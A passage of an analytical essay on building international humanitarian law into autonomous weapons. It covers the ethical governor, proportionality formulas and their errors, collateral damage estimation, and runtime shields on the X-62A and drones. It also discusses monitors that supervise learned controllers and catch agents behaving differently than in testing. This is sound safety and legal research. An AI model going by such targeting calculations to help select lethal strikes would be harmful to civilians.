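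Soldiers who break the law nearly always understand what it requires, an ability Schieman thinks people underestimate because it comes so easily to them. Sparrow, in *Robots and respect*, questions the "better than humans" standard because it assumes that outcomes are what counts morally. The law of armed conflict does not excuse an unlawful attack just because another army would have killed more people. Still, reducing civilian deaths would matter a great deal, and in a published exchange with critics Arkin called the existing level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable". His argument gives good reason to study such systems, but whether to deploy one depends on measurements that the governor's demonstrations did not provide.

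### Objections to the design

Many critics focus on the assumption about identification. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that the classification coded rules depend on is extremely hard even for people when fighters wear no uniform. Sharkey's *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012) calls for a ban on robots that choose human targets by themselves, and blames the belief that such robots are inevitable on misunderstandings about the limits of AI.

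Arkin has conceded much of this. In the 2012 paper, he and his co-authors wrote that accurate identification was beyond the state of the art in most situations. They expected machines eventually to surpass people through faster processing, more kinds of sensor and data from many vantage points. In 2017, Arkin judged that ethical software of this kind was probably still "a decade or two away" from the battlefield. The argument from better sensing is persuasive for a camouflaged tank, which another sensor may identify, but much less so for the person with digging tools beside a road, whose status depends on intent.

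The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2011) rejects the comparison with a steam engine in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*. He argues that it suggests a device that corrects deviations from a known right answer, whereas moral conduct also depends on conscience and dissent. He also accuses Arkin of confusing law, rules of engagement and morality. The cemetery constraint is a fair example, since it is a policy filed under the laws of war. The ethical governor is also more like an interlock, which stops a machine when a condition fails, than Watt's device, which continuously adjusted an engine's speed.

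In an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden* ("We would have to be talking about an alternative universe"), Matthias cited the rules of engagement for Kosovo that Arkin quotes. One rule protected civilians and civilian objects, while another made enemy aircraft legitimate targets inside enemy territory, which he took to include civilian airliners. He concluded that the rules contradict each other and cannot guide a machine. The governor resolves this conflict by testing prohibitions first and always letting a prohibition override an obligation. If the perception software recognised the airliner as civilian, the strike would stop.

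Matthias also recalled people who saved lives by refusing orders under the Nazis. A governor can block an order too, regardless of pressure, but only when the order breaks a stored rule, and it cannot reject the rules themselves as criminal.

His objection about interests is the hardest to answer. The owner of a steam engine wants the governor to work, because an engine that runs too fast may destroy itself. An army loses a target whenever its governor vetoes an attack, so it always has a reason to loosen the rules, and the people who write them work in secret. The two-key permission would stop a single careless officer, but both keys belong to the same army. Matthias wants independent outsiders to design such modules and the public to be able to read the code. But publishing every rule would help an enemy work out where its convoys would be safe from attack, so a state that took the objection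 seriously would more plausibly admit outside inspectors who are bound to secrecy.

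## Weighing civilian harm against military advantage

The ethical governor sets the acceptable level of civilian harm by looking up the target's priority in a table. *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, 2022) describes a hybrid architecture that calculates it instead. Neural components forecast the results of each possible attack and score those results for civilian harm and military advantage. Explicit rules then compare the scores and remove the unlawful attacks. *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) revises the design and rewrites its formulas. Both papers describe a hypothetical system and do not specify how a military would build the individual parts.

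### From the situation to a list of lawful attacks

The framework follows the targeting cycle that American and NATO forces use. A commander sets goals, studies possible targets, compares weapons, assigns one, carries out the attack and assesses the result. The researchers call each complete combination of target, weapon, ammunition and delivery method a "decision", so bombing the third truck in a convoy and hitting the same truck with a missile are two decisions.

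| Module | Input | Output | What the papers provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option generator | Intelligence and the general situation | All available decisions | Nothing, because they assume it is feasible |
| Parameter extraction | Decisions | Weapon, timing and other details | A definition |
| Distinction (added in 2023) | Decisions and their details | Decisions not aimed at protected people or objects | Nothing, because they take it as given |
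| Result prediction | Situation and remaining decisions | Possible results, each with a probability | A definition |
| Evaluation | Situation and results | Scores for each result | Two methods in outline |
| Expected evaluation | Scores and probabilities | Average scores for each decision | A formula |
| Treaty check | Details and a list of forbidden features | Decisions without forbidden features | A formula, but no list |
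| Goals check | Average scores and the commander's minimum levels | Decisions that achieve enough | A formula |
| Choice between targets | Average scores | Decisions that pass Article 57(3) | A formula |
| Proportionality | Average scores | Decisions whose harm is not excessive | A formula |
| Harm minimisation | Average scores | Decisions that minimise harm | A formula |
| Joining | Results of the five checks | Decisions that passed all of them | A formula |
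| Ordering | Lawful decisions and their scores | A list with the greatest military advantage first | A formula |

The researchers call the first six modules the cognitive part and the rest the reasoning part. They accept neural networks in the cognitive part because the law does not expect a commander to explain exactly how much weight each extra casualty received. They argue that the legal tests must be explicit so that people can later check why the system chose an attack, which builds on their separate work on transparency.

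Almost all of the difficulty lies in the cognitive part. For example, the distinction module would have to recognise the surrendering driver and the patients in the apartment building. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that it would need sophisticated recognition software and expect early success only with easier tasks, such as telling military aircraft from civilian ones.

The evaluation module turns a predicted result, such as "four trucks destroyed, one civilian dead", into numbers. It could use a formula based on the weapon and the numbers of soldiers, civilians and buildings. Alternatively, people could score many sample results, and engineers could use these to train a network to score new ones.

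A military does not have to use the whole chain. A commander might delegate only harm minimisation to a drone, or use the proportionality module for advice. The system can also rerun the tests whenever new intelligence arrives, as the duty to cancel an attack requires.

### The formulas of 2022

The three main tests use only two numbers for each decision, its incidental harm (IH) and its military advantage (MA). Kwik and colleagues write the proportionality rule as a ratio:

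IH / MA ≤ p

The number p is the most harm the system allows per unit of advantage. If p is 0.5, an attack with an advantage of 10 may cause harm of up to 5.

The second test implements the duty in Article 57(3) to choose the target that endangers civilians least when several offer a similar advantage:

if MA(x) ≈ MA(y) and IH(x) < IH(y), select x; else select y

The formula's "else" covers cases that the treaty rule does not. Suppose x is a depot with an advantage of 10 and a harm of 1, and y is a checkpoint with an advantage of 2 and a harm of 5. Article 57(3) does not apply because the advantages are not similar, but the formula still selects the checkpoint. If the programmer enters the same two targets in the opposite order, the formula selects the depot.

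The 2023 version removes this fault. A decision passes unless another decision offers the same advantage and leaves civilians better off. But the new formula replaces "similar" with "equal". A network that outputs scores such as 7.31 and 7.32 will hardly ever produce two equal scores, so the test would rarely reject anything.

The third test covers the duty to minimise harm through the choice of weapons and methods. The system selects the decision with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage:

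select y if IH(y) / MA(y) < IH(x) / MA(x) for every other x

### When the lowest ratio harms more people

Suppose the drone has two ways to attack the convoy:

| Option | Advantage | Harm | Harm ÷ advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 0.20 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

With p at 0.5, both options are proportionate. The minimisation rule selects A because its ratio is lower, although A causes twice as much harm.

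Article 57 requires all feasible precautions to minimise incidental harm, and does not mention harm per unit of advantage. Read alone, the word "minimise" supports B.

Kwik and colleagues base their defence of the ratio on the word "feasible". Commanders may consider whether an attack will succeed, and if a precaution would reduce military advantage too much, they may choose an option that better balances civilian harm and military advantage. Option B halves the harm but reduces the advantage by 60%, so a commander could reasonably reject it in some circumstances.

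Whether the commander may choose A over B depends on what the attack is for. Suppose A destroys ten trucks and B destroys four. If the commander wants to block a narrow road until morning, four wrecks may do that as well as ten. B is then feasible, and choosing A would probably breach the duty. If every truck carries shells for tonight's battle, six will get through under B, and A is easier to justify. The rule selects A in both cases because the ratio is the same.

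A would still fail in the first case even if it passed the proportionality test, because precautions are a separate condition, as an ICRC report on an expert meeting confirms.

If A and B were attacks on different targets, Article 57(3) would not require choosing B, because military advantages of 10 and 4 are not similar.

The ratio can also favour attacks that achieve almost nothing. If a third option, C, has an advantage of 0.5 and a harm of 0.05, its ratio of 0.10 makes it the only option that passes the minimisation test. But if the commander's goals require an advantage of at least 3, C fails the goals check. A and B meet the goals but fail minimisation. No option passes every test, so the system vetoes the whole attack. This false veto arises because the system applies each test separately to the full set of options.

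A rule closer to the treaty would remove the options that fall short of the commander's goal and then choose the least harmful of the rest:

select the lowest IH among the options with MA ≥ g

Here g is the advantage the attack needs to achieve. With g at 4, the system chooses B, and with g at 8 it chooses A. The commander makes the judgement about feasibility by setting g for the mission, and can explain that choice afterwards. An officer could still abuse this by setting g just above the advantage of the safer option, but an investigator could at least ask why the attack needed an advantage of 5 when 4 would have blocked the road.

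### A proportionality test that is the wrong way round

The 2023 paper replaces the harm score with a score for civilian welfare, written Civ, which falls as harm rises. The journal printed the new proportionality test as

MA ≤ p × Civ

An attack that meets this condition passes. The table compares the condition with the 2022 test for three invented attacks, with p = 1 and welfare equal to 1 divided by harm.

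| Attack | Advantage | Harm | Welfare | 2022 test | 2023 test as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 | Passes | Passes |
| Second | 10 | 0.2 | 5 | Passes | Fails |
| Third | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | Fails | Passes |

The printed formula rejects the second attack, which offers ten times the advantage of the first for a fifth of the harm, and permits the third, which does great harm for almost no advantage. Both results are the reverse of what the rule requires. The goals check might stop the third attack for achieving too little, but the proportionality test is supposed to stop it for harming too many people.

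This is almost certainly a slip, because the same paper describes the rule correctly in words and its minimisation formula is right. The correct version follows from substituting 1/Civ for IH in the 2022 test:

MA × Civ ≥ 1 / p

A reviewer could easily miss the mistake because the printed formula responds correctly to changes in civilian harm. If the harm falls and the advantage stays the same, welfare rises and the attack becomes more likely to pass, as it should. The error appears only when the advantage changes, so test cases that varied the number of civilians but kept the same target would not reveal it.

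Reversing the inequality also fails, because MA ≥ p × Civ would require more military advantage from an attack the safer it was for civilians. With p = 1, an attack with an advantage of 5 would fail the test if its civilian welfare score were 10 but pass if the score were 1.

The formula references in the paper's list of modules are also misleading. They are all off by three, probably because an earlier draft contained more formulas, so the entry for the proportionality module points to the formula for weapons treaties. A programmer who followed that reference would check for banned ammunition and never compare civilian harm with military advantage.

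Neither mistake has endangered anyone, because the framework controls no weapon. But both remained in a published paper whose main subject is a handful of short formulas, and a real rule base might contain hundreds. Readable formulas help only if somebody works through them with numbers. Lawyers could require that in any proportionality test, whatever its notation, more harm never turns a failure into a pass and more advantage never turns a pass into a failure. Software can check both requirements automatically, and the check on advantage would have caught this error. The 2022 paper called for formal and legal verification of every test.

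### Averaging over uncertain results

An attack can turn out in several ways, so the framework averages the scores:

expected score = sum of P(result) × score(result)

If a strike has a 90% chance of killing nobody and a 10% chance of killing 30 people on a passing bus, its expected harm is 3 deaths. The system treats it the same as a strike that is certain to kill 3. A commander might see a large difference between the two, particularly if waiting a minute would let the bus pass.

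The switch from harm to welfare makes averaging more dangerous. Take an attack with a 90% chance of a harm score of 1 and a 10% chance of a harm score of 100. Its average harm is 10.9. If each welfare score is 1 divided by the harm, the average welfare is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.901

An attack certain to cause a harm of about 1.1 would have the same welfare score, so the score barely reflects the one-in-ten chance of a catastrophe, even though the arithmetic is correct. Engineers can avoid this by averaging the harm first and then converting the average into a welfare score.

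Zurek and colleagues also count only results whose probability exceeds a threshold t, meant to represent a reasonable chance. Suppose t is 5%, and a bomb has a 4% chance of bringing down the apartment building with 200 people inside. The system leaves out that risk, even though it amounts to 8 expected deaths. The assessment also depends on how finely the prediction module divides the possibilities. A 12% chance that people in the taxi die would count if the module listed it as one result, but not if it listed four versions of the event at 3% each.

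The law does not require commanders to consider every remote possibility, so some cut-off is reasonable, but it is less clear that it should be a single number. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, describe a tendency to count harm or advantage only when its certainty reaches a particular threshold. The threshold t would build that tendency into software. A safer version would use a lower threshold for outcomes that kill many people.

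### Experiments and later models

Zurek, Mohajeriparizi and colleagues tested part of the design in *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), a six-page conference paper that presented a formal model and its experimental verification. According to the 2023 paper, they broke military advantage and civilian welfare down into more specific values, such as ground gained and disruption of enemy activity, and gave a method for combining these values into the two general scores. Their experiments covered some of the legal tests.

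Experiments on the tests can show that the rules work once the scores exist, but not whether the scores are good. The 2023 paper identifies the scoring as the main difficulty and the most controversial element of the approach, and it leaves to future work an experiment on whether engineers can obtain the scoring function at all. A useful experiment would ask experienced commanders and military lawyers to judge a set of attacks, then compare their judgments with the system's on attacks it had not seen in training.

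*Values, Proportionality, and Uncertainty in Military Autonomous Devices* (2024) continues this line of work. It is a position paper on how to account for the uncertainty in every attack when scoring harm and advantage.

In *Hybrid AI Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, Maathuis and Scharringa combine a neural network with fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the harm is high" can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. Fuzzy logic suits vague terms better than a sharp limit does, but someone still has to decide how true that statement is for five deaths.

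*Tackling Uncertainty Through Probabilistic Modelling of Proportionality in Military Operations* uses Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one fact depends on others. One of its two models classifies an engagement as proportional or disproportional, and the other assigns it a degree of proportionality. A classifier like this draws the line between acceptable and excessive harm using many probabilities, so it lacks one of the clearest advantages of the Kwik framework, a single p that a lawyer can question.

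### How armed forces estimate collateral damage

Militaries already calculate the civilian harm side of the comparison. American planners use a method called collateral damage estimation, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out in a standing instruction. They first confirm the target and check whether any civilian or protected buildings are close enough for the intended weapon to damage them. If so, they repeat the check with a smaller weapon, a delayed fuse that makes the bomb explode below ground, or a different angle of attack. They estimate casualties only if civilian buildings remain at risk after these changes.

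In simplified form, the estimate for a building is

casualties = affected floor area × people per square metre × share of them harmed

Suppose a blast would reach 500 square metres of the apartment building, which holds 4 people per 100 square metres at night. If planners expect half of the people in that area to be killed or injured, the estimate is 10 casualties. If half as many residents are at home during the day, it falls to 5. The density comes from tables for types of building and times of day, unless someone has watched the building and counted the people there.

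The estimate of civilian deaths helps determine who must approve a strike. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for strikes expected to kill more than 30 civilians. Such a cut-off does not define "excessive" harm, which depends on the military importance of the target. A strike expected to kill two civilians may therefore be unlawful, while one expected to kill 40 may be lawful.

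Zurek and colleagues note that advanced estimation software has predicted incidental harm quite accurately in planned strikes. Those strikes offer favourable conditions, with a fixed building and days to study it. The American method, as published, leaves out secondary explosions, weapons that malfunction, and passers-by whose presence nobody can predict, such as people in moving cars. These gaps matter for the convoy, because a truck full of shells could explode and do more damage than the bomb that hit it. A drone could detect the taxi and add it to the estimate, but it may not be able to detect what the trucks are carrying.

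Other omitted harms occur later. A 2018 research paper from the London institute Chatham House concludes that injury to civilians includes disease, and that damage to civilian objects includes damage to the natural environment. It also finds no reason in principle to exclude mental harm, although such harm is currently difficult to identify and quantify. An attacker must count all these harms if the attack would cause them and they are reasonably foreseeable. An attacker cannot use a blast radius to estimate how many patients will die the following week because the strike cut a hospital's power. The 2023 framework does include foreseeable indirect effects in its definition of incidental harm, so its prediction module would need much more than today's blast and population data.

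No comparable routine exists for military advantage. Planners can estimate how likely a bomb is to destroy a bridge, but the advantage depends on what the enemy would have moved across it and whether another bridge is open.

### Whether one scale can hold both sides

Even perfect forecasts would not solve the harder problem of weighing civilian deaths against destroyed trucks, which have no common unit. Zurek and colleagues accept much of this objection. They write that every commander would prefer 5 civilian deaths to 10, but it is much less clear whether a health worker's death is graver than a farmer's, or whether destroying a museum and its art is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside. If the enemy's high command met in either building, equally reasonable commanders could disagree about whether to attack.

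The law's reasonable-attacker standard allows for such disagreement, so a court would not look for one correct ratio. One question in Johns and colleagues' test of military language models is about an attack expected to kill 15 civilians for a "significant" advantage. The answer they mark as correct only restates the rules on proportionality and precautions. It gives no number and leaves open whether 15 deaths would be too many.

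Because advantage and harm have no common scale, an engineer's choice of scale can change which attack the software selects. For example, one option might have an advantage of 10 and a harm of 5, and another an advantage of 5.5 and a harm of 1. The 2023 minimisation rule selects the option with the highest product of advantage and welfare. If welfare is 1 divided by harm, the products are 2 and 5.5, and the rule selects the second option. If welfare is instead 10 minus harm, the products are 50 and 49.5, and the rule selects the first, which does five times the harm. Both formulas give a higher welfare score to less harm, and nothing in the law of armed conflict favours one over the other.

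A policy note from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, HCSS (2025), also warns that AI tools may reduce proportionality to "mere numerical computations" and sideline legal reasoning and ethical deliberation. The concern is plausible because an officer under time pressure may find it easier to accept a computed ratio of 0.2 than to ask whether the attack can wait.

Taylor Woodcock, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, co-wrote *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022) with Zurek, Magdalena Pacholska and van Engers. The paper proposed a weighting model for decision-support software. In a later article, however, as summarised by the Asser Institute (2023), Woodcock concluded that these systems cannot currently make the contextual, qualitative judgements that proportionality requires.

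A good reply to the broadest version of the objection is that commanders have to compare civilian harm with military advantage somehow, whether or not they write anything down. Chatham House describes the assessment as giving each a value or weight and then balancing the two. *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, a more critical work, argues that proportionality itself rests on cost-benefit analysis, which is why AI fits it so readily. Explicit scores could at least reveal when a commander values civilian lives less in one village than in another.

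Zurek and colleagues reply more narrowly that people can still supply the scores. In one version, a commander scores the harm and advantage of each attack, and the software only applies the tests. In the other, the system scores attacks itself, using a formula people wrote or training examples they labelled. The researchers leave open whether this indirect influence amounts to human control.

The first version answers the objection much better, because the person giving the score knows the circumstances of the attack. But it also removes much of the autonomy, and a commander who wants a strike to pass can enter 9 for its advantage instead of 6. In the second version, annotators score written examples, perhaps years before the attack. If half of them score a result at 2 and half at 8, ordinary regression will predict about 5, a score that none of them gave. The law allows reasonable people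 to disagree in this way, but the network's single score doesn't show that they did.

### Who chooses p

Kwik and colleagues define p as the threshold of excessiveness but do not say who sets it. It could be a commander, a ministry or the programmer who fills in the settings file. The people who score the examples also influence which attacks the system permits, whoever sets p. If they double every advantage score, every ratio of harm to advantage halves, and the system permits the same attacks as it would if p were doubled. An officer who approves p = 0.5 without seeing the scoring guide therefore does not know how many civilian deaths that allows.

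The choice of annotators therefore matters as much as the choice of p. The 2023 paper suggests adapting a method from online democratic deliberation to collect the labels. Members of the public might give civilian lives more weight than serving officers would, or less weight when the civilians are foreign. Neither group's judgments would necessarily match those of the reasonable commander. Lawyers also disagree about where the balance should lie. *Determining Excessiveness and a Plea for Tilting the Balance Towards Humanity* (Boogaard, 2019) argues for shifting it towards civilians, which in this framework would mean a lower p or higher scores for harm.

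A fixed p also makes acceptable harm proportional to advantage. If an advantage of 10 justifies 5 deaths, an advantage of 100 justifies 50. The framework lets commanders limit this by including a minimum level of civilian welfare in their goals, as well as a minimum advantage. The welfare minimum caps the acceptable harm, however valuable the target is.

Such numbers are most defensible as rules of engagement. A commander, advised by a lawyer, could set p and the ceiling so low that hardly any reasonable officer would call the permitted harm excessive, and approve them together with the scoring guide. Attacks above either limit would go to a person for judgement, and a drone without a radio link would hold fire. These rules would produce many false vetoes.

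## Enforcing rules while the robot moves and the scene changes

A strike that was lawful when the drone selected it can become unlawful before the bomb lands. Suppose an attack on the convoy passes every test, and ten seconds later a school bus stops beside the third truck. The estimate of civilian harm is now wrong, and at 40 metres a second the drone has flown another 400 metres. The checks therefore have to run throughout the mission, and the drone has to be able to act on a changed result in time.

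### The duty to cancel or suspend

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military, that it has special protection, or that the expected incidental harm would be excessive. Cancelling and suspending require different software. If the trucks turn out to be ambulances, the drone should stop treating them as targets. If a bus is merely passing, the drone can wait, but it has to run every test again before it resumes because the scene has changed.

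The duty to cancel or suspend an attack depends on what has "become apparent", so a drone that never rechecked the scene would never trigger it. That would be a weak defence for its designers, since the same article requires constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations. How often the drone should check depends partly on how far things can move between checks. A bus at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 140 metres in ten seconds.

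### Rules about time

Ordinary logic describes a single moment. Temporal logic adds operators such as "always", "once" and "since", so that a rule can refer to the order and timing of events. For example:

always (release → once within the last 2 s: confirmed)

The drone may release a weapon only if its software has confirmed the target's identity within the previous two seconds. A program can enforce this rule by storing the time of the latest confirmation and blocking any release more than two seconds after it.

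The rule has a gap. Suppose the software confirms a military truck, a second later the camera picks out a red cross on its side, and half a second after that the controller proposes a release. The confirmation is only 1.5 seconds old, so the release passes. The designer has to add that nothing has refuted the identification since:

always (release → (not refuted since confirmed) and the confirmation is at most 2 s old)

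The program should also measure a confirmation's age from the moment the camera took the picture. If the drone takes a second to process each image and the program counts from when the result arrives, a confirmation recorded as two seconds old rests on a picture taken three seconds ago. A truck at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 42 metres in those three seconds.

The duty to cancel also fits this notation, with a deadline:

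always (refuted → within 1 s: abort)

This rule is harder to enforce than the first two. The drone can obey those by not firing, but it has to act to obey this one, and it may no longer be physically able to.

### How a runtime shield works

Suppose the drone is flying straight towards the edge of a forbidden zone around the hospital at 40 metres a second, and needs 3 seconds to turn away. A simple shield assumes that it keeps closing at full speed until the turn is complete:

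40 m/s × 3 s = 120 m

The shield must therefore act at least 120 metres before the line. At 100 metres the drone has not yet broken a rule, but on this assumption it can no longer avoid doing so. A half-second delay in sending the command adds 20 metres and a possible position error adds 40, so the shield must act at least 180 metres before the line.

The assumption is cautious, because a turning drone approaches the line more and more slowly. In a steady 90-degree turn lasting 3 seconds, it gets only about 76 metres closer, so a shield that calculates the whole curve can wait longer before it intervenes.

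In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) built a shield of this more exact kind for the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental controllers. The shield has the three parts that any runtime shield needs.

The first is a model that describes the jet with eight numbers: three orientation angles, north and east position, altitude, roll rate and g-force. It treats the jet as a single point and ignores wind.

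The second part is the safe set, which contains every state from which the aircraft can still avoid a violation. There are too many variables to list all these states, so the shield tests only the current one. It simulates an escape manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, starting from that state. If the simulated aircraft completes the turn without breaking any limit, the current state is in the safe set. The margin is the closest the simulated path comes to any limit.

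The third part is the replacement action. This shield does not switch abruptly to the escape turn but mixes it with the pilot's command:

command = (1 − s) × pilot's command + s × escape command

s = e^(−β × margin)

When the margin is large, s is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. When the margin reaches zero, s is 1 and the shield has full control. The constant β sets how early the shield starts to intervene. Mixing their commands works for steering but not for firing, because a drone cannot partly release a bomb.

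Singletary and colleagues cite proofs that this method keeps the modelled aircraft inside the safe set. They tested it in five flights in September 2024, with a human pilot who deliberately tried to break the limits on g-force, altitude and position. The shield passed all 14 test points, but in the g-force test the jet briefly exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because it responded to commands slightly late. The proofs apply to the real aircraft only if the margins are wide enough to cover such differences from the model.

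### Shields for controllers that learn

Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. During flight, a simple, verified controller supervises a more complex one that nobody can fully verify. The computer scientist Lui Sha described an early version, the Simplex architecture, in 2001.

Shields for neural networks grew out of reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error, rewarding good results. Trial and error is dangerous on a real machine, so in 2018 Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues proposed generating a shield automatically from a temporal logic rule and a simplified model of the surroundings. The learner could then try only the actions the shield allowed. *Integrating Neurosymbolic AI in Advanced Air Mobility* (Acharya, Sharifi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of civil aviation research, describes the same use of logical constraints, often based on American aviation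 regulations, to filter a network's outputs during training. Engineers should leave such a shield on after training, because a network that was never allowed to cross a boundary may not have learned to stay behind it.

These shields sort actions into safe and unsafe. Wen-Chi Yang and colleagues introduced probabilistic logic shields in 2023 for cases where the sensors leave it uncertain whether an action is safe. The shield multiplies the probability the network assigns to each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

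| Action | Network's preference | Probability of being safe | Product | New preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Turn right | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.32 |

The shield makes the risky left turn less likely, but the drone still takes it about two-thirds of the time. That may be acceptable while a network is learning to avoid obstacles in a simulator. A rule against attacking a hospital also needs a cut-off below which the shield removes the action altogether.

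*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a trial closer to military use. In a simulation of the X-62A, a runtime shield constrained a network trained by reinforcement learning. After the researchers tuned its settings, the shield kept the jet within its limits.

### The Constitutional Controller

A drone can break a rule even when its plan obeys them all, because no aircraft flies exactly where its controller sends it. *The Constitutional Controller* (Kohaut, Divo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a hybrid architecture for small civilian drones. People write the rules in probabilistic logic, and a neural component, trained on recordings of test flights, predicts how far the drone will stray from its intended position at a given speed, heading and controller setting. The researchers call this prediction self-doubt.

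The software first calculates the probability that the drone would comply with the rules at each point on the map. It then averages this over the places where the drone might really end up. Finally it searches for the path with the lowest total cost, where each point on the path adds

cost = −α × log(probability of compliance) + β × travel time

The team tested the controller on a palm-sized quadcopter flying between two pads in a laboratory. The rules barred it from flying over red blocks or close to yellow ones, and limited its speed over green ones to 0.8 metres a second. A comparison system had the same rules and map but no estimate of its own error. Each system made 15 flights at each of three speeds.

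The comparison system crashed in 11 of its 45 flights. All 11 crashes happened at the highest speed, when it tried to fly between the yellow blocks. The Constitutional Controller did not crash, because it chose a wider route at that speed. This is good evidence for measuring a drone's errors and feeding them into its rules. An armed drone that has to stay 500 metres from a hospital would need a larger margin at high speed for the same reason.

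However, the formula can still let the drone risk a violation. A violation that is certain carries an infinite penalty, but one that is only probable carries a finite penalty, which a long enough detour can exceed. Kohaut and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of α affects how much risk the drone takes. The blocks also did not move, so the flights did not test how the controller handles a changing scene.

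### The GURU gate

Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, describe a much larger system from the American company MSBAI, which uses neural components for engineering simulations, satellite tracking and teams of simulated aircraft. Learned models propose actions, and a rule component checks each consequential action against hard limits before it reaches a tool or a motor. The rule component blocks the action, ranks it lower, switches to a fallback or refers it to a person, depending on how serious the violation is.

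The paper's best-known result is a score that fell from 98% to 85% when the rules were switched off, which the paper later calls a 13-point drop in "compliance". The score measures how well the system's computer grids captured the thin layer of air next to an aircraft's skin, across 312 aircraft shapes. It comes from the group's earlier work with an older grid generator. Removing either of two learned components lowered the score further, by 23 and 18 points. The experiment shows that explicit rules improved the grids, but it provides no evidence about whether a robot would obey orders.

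GURU's simulated aircraft teams are more relevant. Here the rules reject any tactic for which too few aircraft or radio links remain, and force a fallback if no tactic qualifies. The paper calls the remaining tactics "legal", but only in the sense of a legal move in chess. The prototype treated flying too close together as one of several penalties, rather than forbidding it with a hard rule. Further training raised the share of successful missions from 56.1% to 69.5%, but the share with a collision also rose, from 2.1% to 3.9%. Grosvenor and colleagues say collisions could increase as performance improved because keeping the aircraft apart was not a hard constraint.

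Neither GURU nor the Constitutional Controller tests compliance with the law of armed conflict. The closest evidence from military aircraft is also about flight safety, but some of it comes from years of operational use.

### Ground-collision avoidance

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a profile of the terrain. When the two touch, according to a U.S. Air Force article, the autopilot takes over, rolls the jet upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear.

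During development, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to a second U.S. Air Force article. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits it with saving 10 F-16s and 11 pilots between 2014 and July 2020. Aviation Week reports that the U.S. Navy will begin fitting it to two more types of jet. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) ("Israeli F-16s to get American ground-collision avoidance system") reports that Israel's F-16s will soon have it.

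The F-22 uses a simpler version, with a fixed minimum altitude that the pilot sets. In June 2020 a disoriented pilot over Alaska rolled an F-22 almost upside down and dived at about 600 miles an hour. The software recovered the jet about 2,600 feet above the ground. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts this and two other F-22 incidents as saves, while the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts only the Alaska incident. In one of the disputed cases, the software sounded an alarm and the pilot recovered without further help.

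Two expert organisations could not agree on how often a shield had worked, even with flight records to study. A legal shield's record would be harder to assess. A jet that had kept diving would have hit the ground, but if a legal shield vetoes a strike on a truck, nobody may ever find out who was inside.

### Learned agents on the X-62A

The X-62A flights are the best-documented case of neural networks flying a fighter under rules. In DARPA's earlier simulated dogfights, AI agents beat human pilots five times out of five. But Defense News (2024) notes that nobody had yet trained them to follow safety limits, training rules or weapons engagement zones. The agents could use manoeuvres that might have broken a real jet.

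Between December 2022 and September 2023, the programme made 21 test flights with agents at the controls and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that in dogfights against a piloted F-16 the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, a speed that covers that distance in about 1.1 seconds. Safety pilots on board could switch the agent off but never had to during the dogfights.

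Two methods kept the agents within limits. For flight safety, the jet has a separate shield, which engineers first proved in the late 1990s. According to The Air Current, it monitors more than 200 limits, and when the jet approaches one, it disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to the safety pilot. For the combat rules, the Pentagon described new ways to train agents and test their compliance. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes the Pentagon's list of what it called ethical requirements: "combat training rules, weapons engagement zones, and clear avenues of fire".

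Those requirements resemble rules of engagement, so they are the closest match here for a military robot. But training an agent to follow a rule does not check each action as the agent takes it, and neither Kohler nor DefenseScoop reports how often an agent broke a rule. The setting was also controlled. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the X-62A work did not yet include real-world sensors, uncooperative opponents, or missions other than air combat.

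Later tests have narrowed some of these gaps. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes an April 2026 test in which an agent used live infrared data to intercept an airborne target, and a parallel programme that tested "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user. The Aviationist (2026) reports that another 2026 programme, which trained agents to evade missiles, included software that monitors whether an agent behaves in the air as it did in simulation. If an agent stops behaving as it did in testing, there is good reason to switch to a fallback, whatever rule is at stake.

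### When the limit is legal instead of physical

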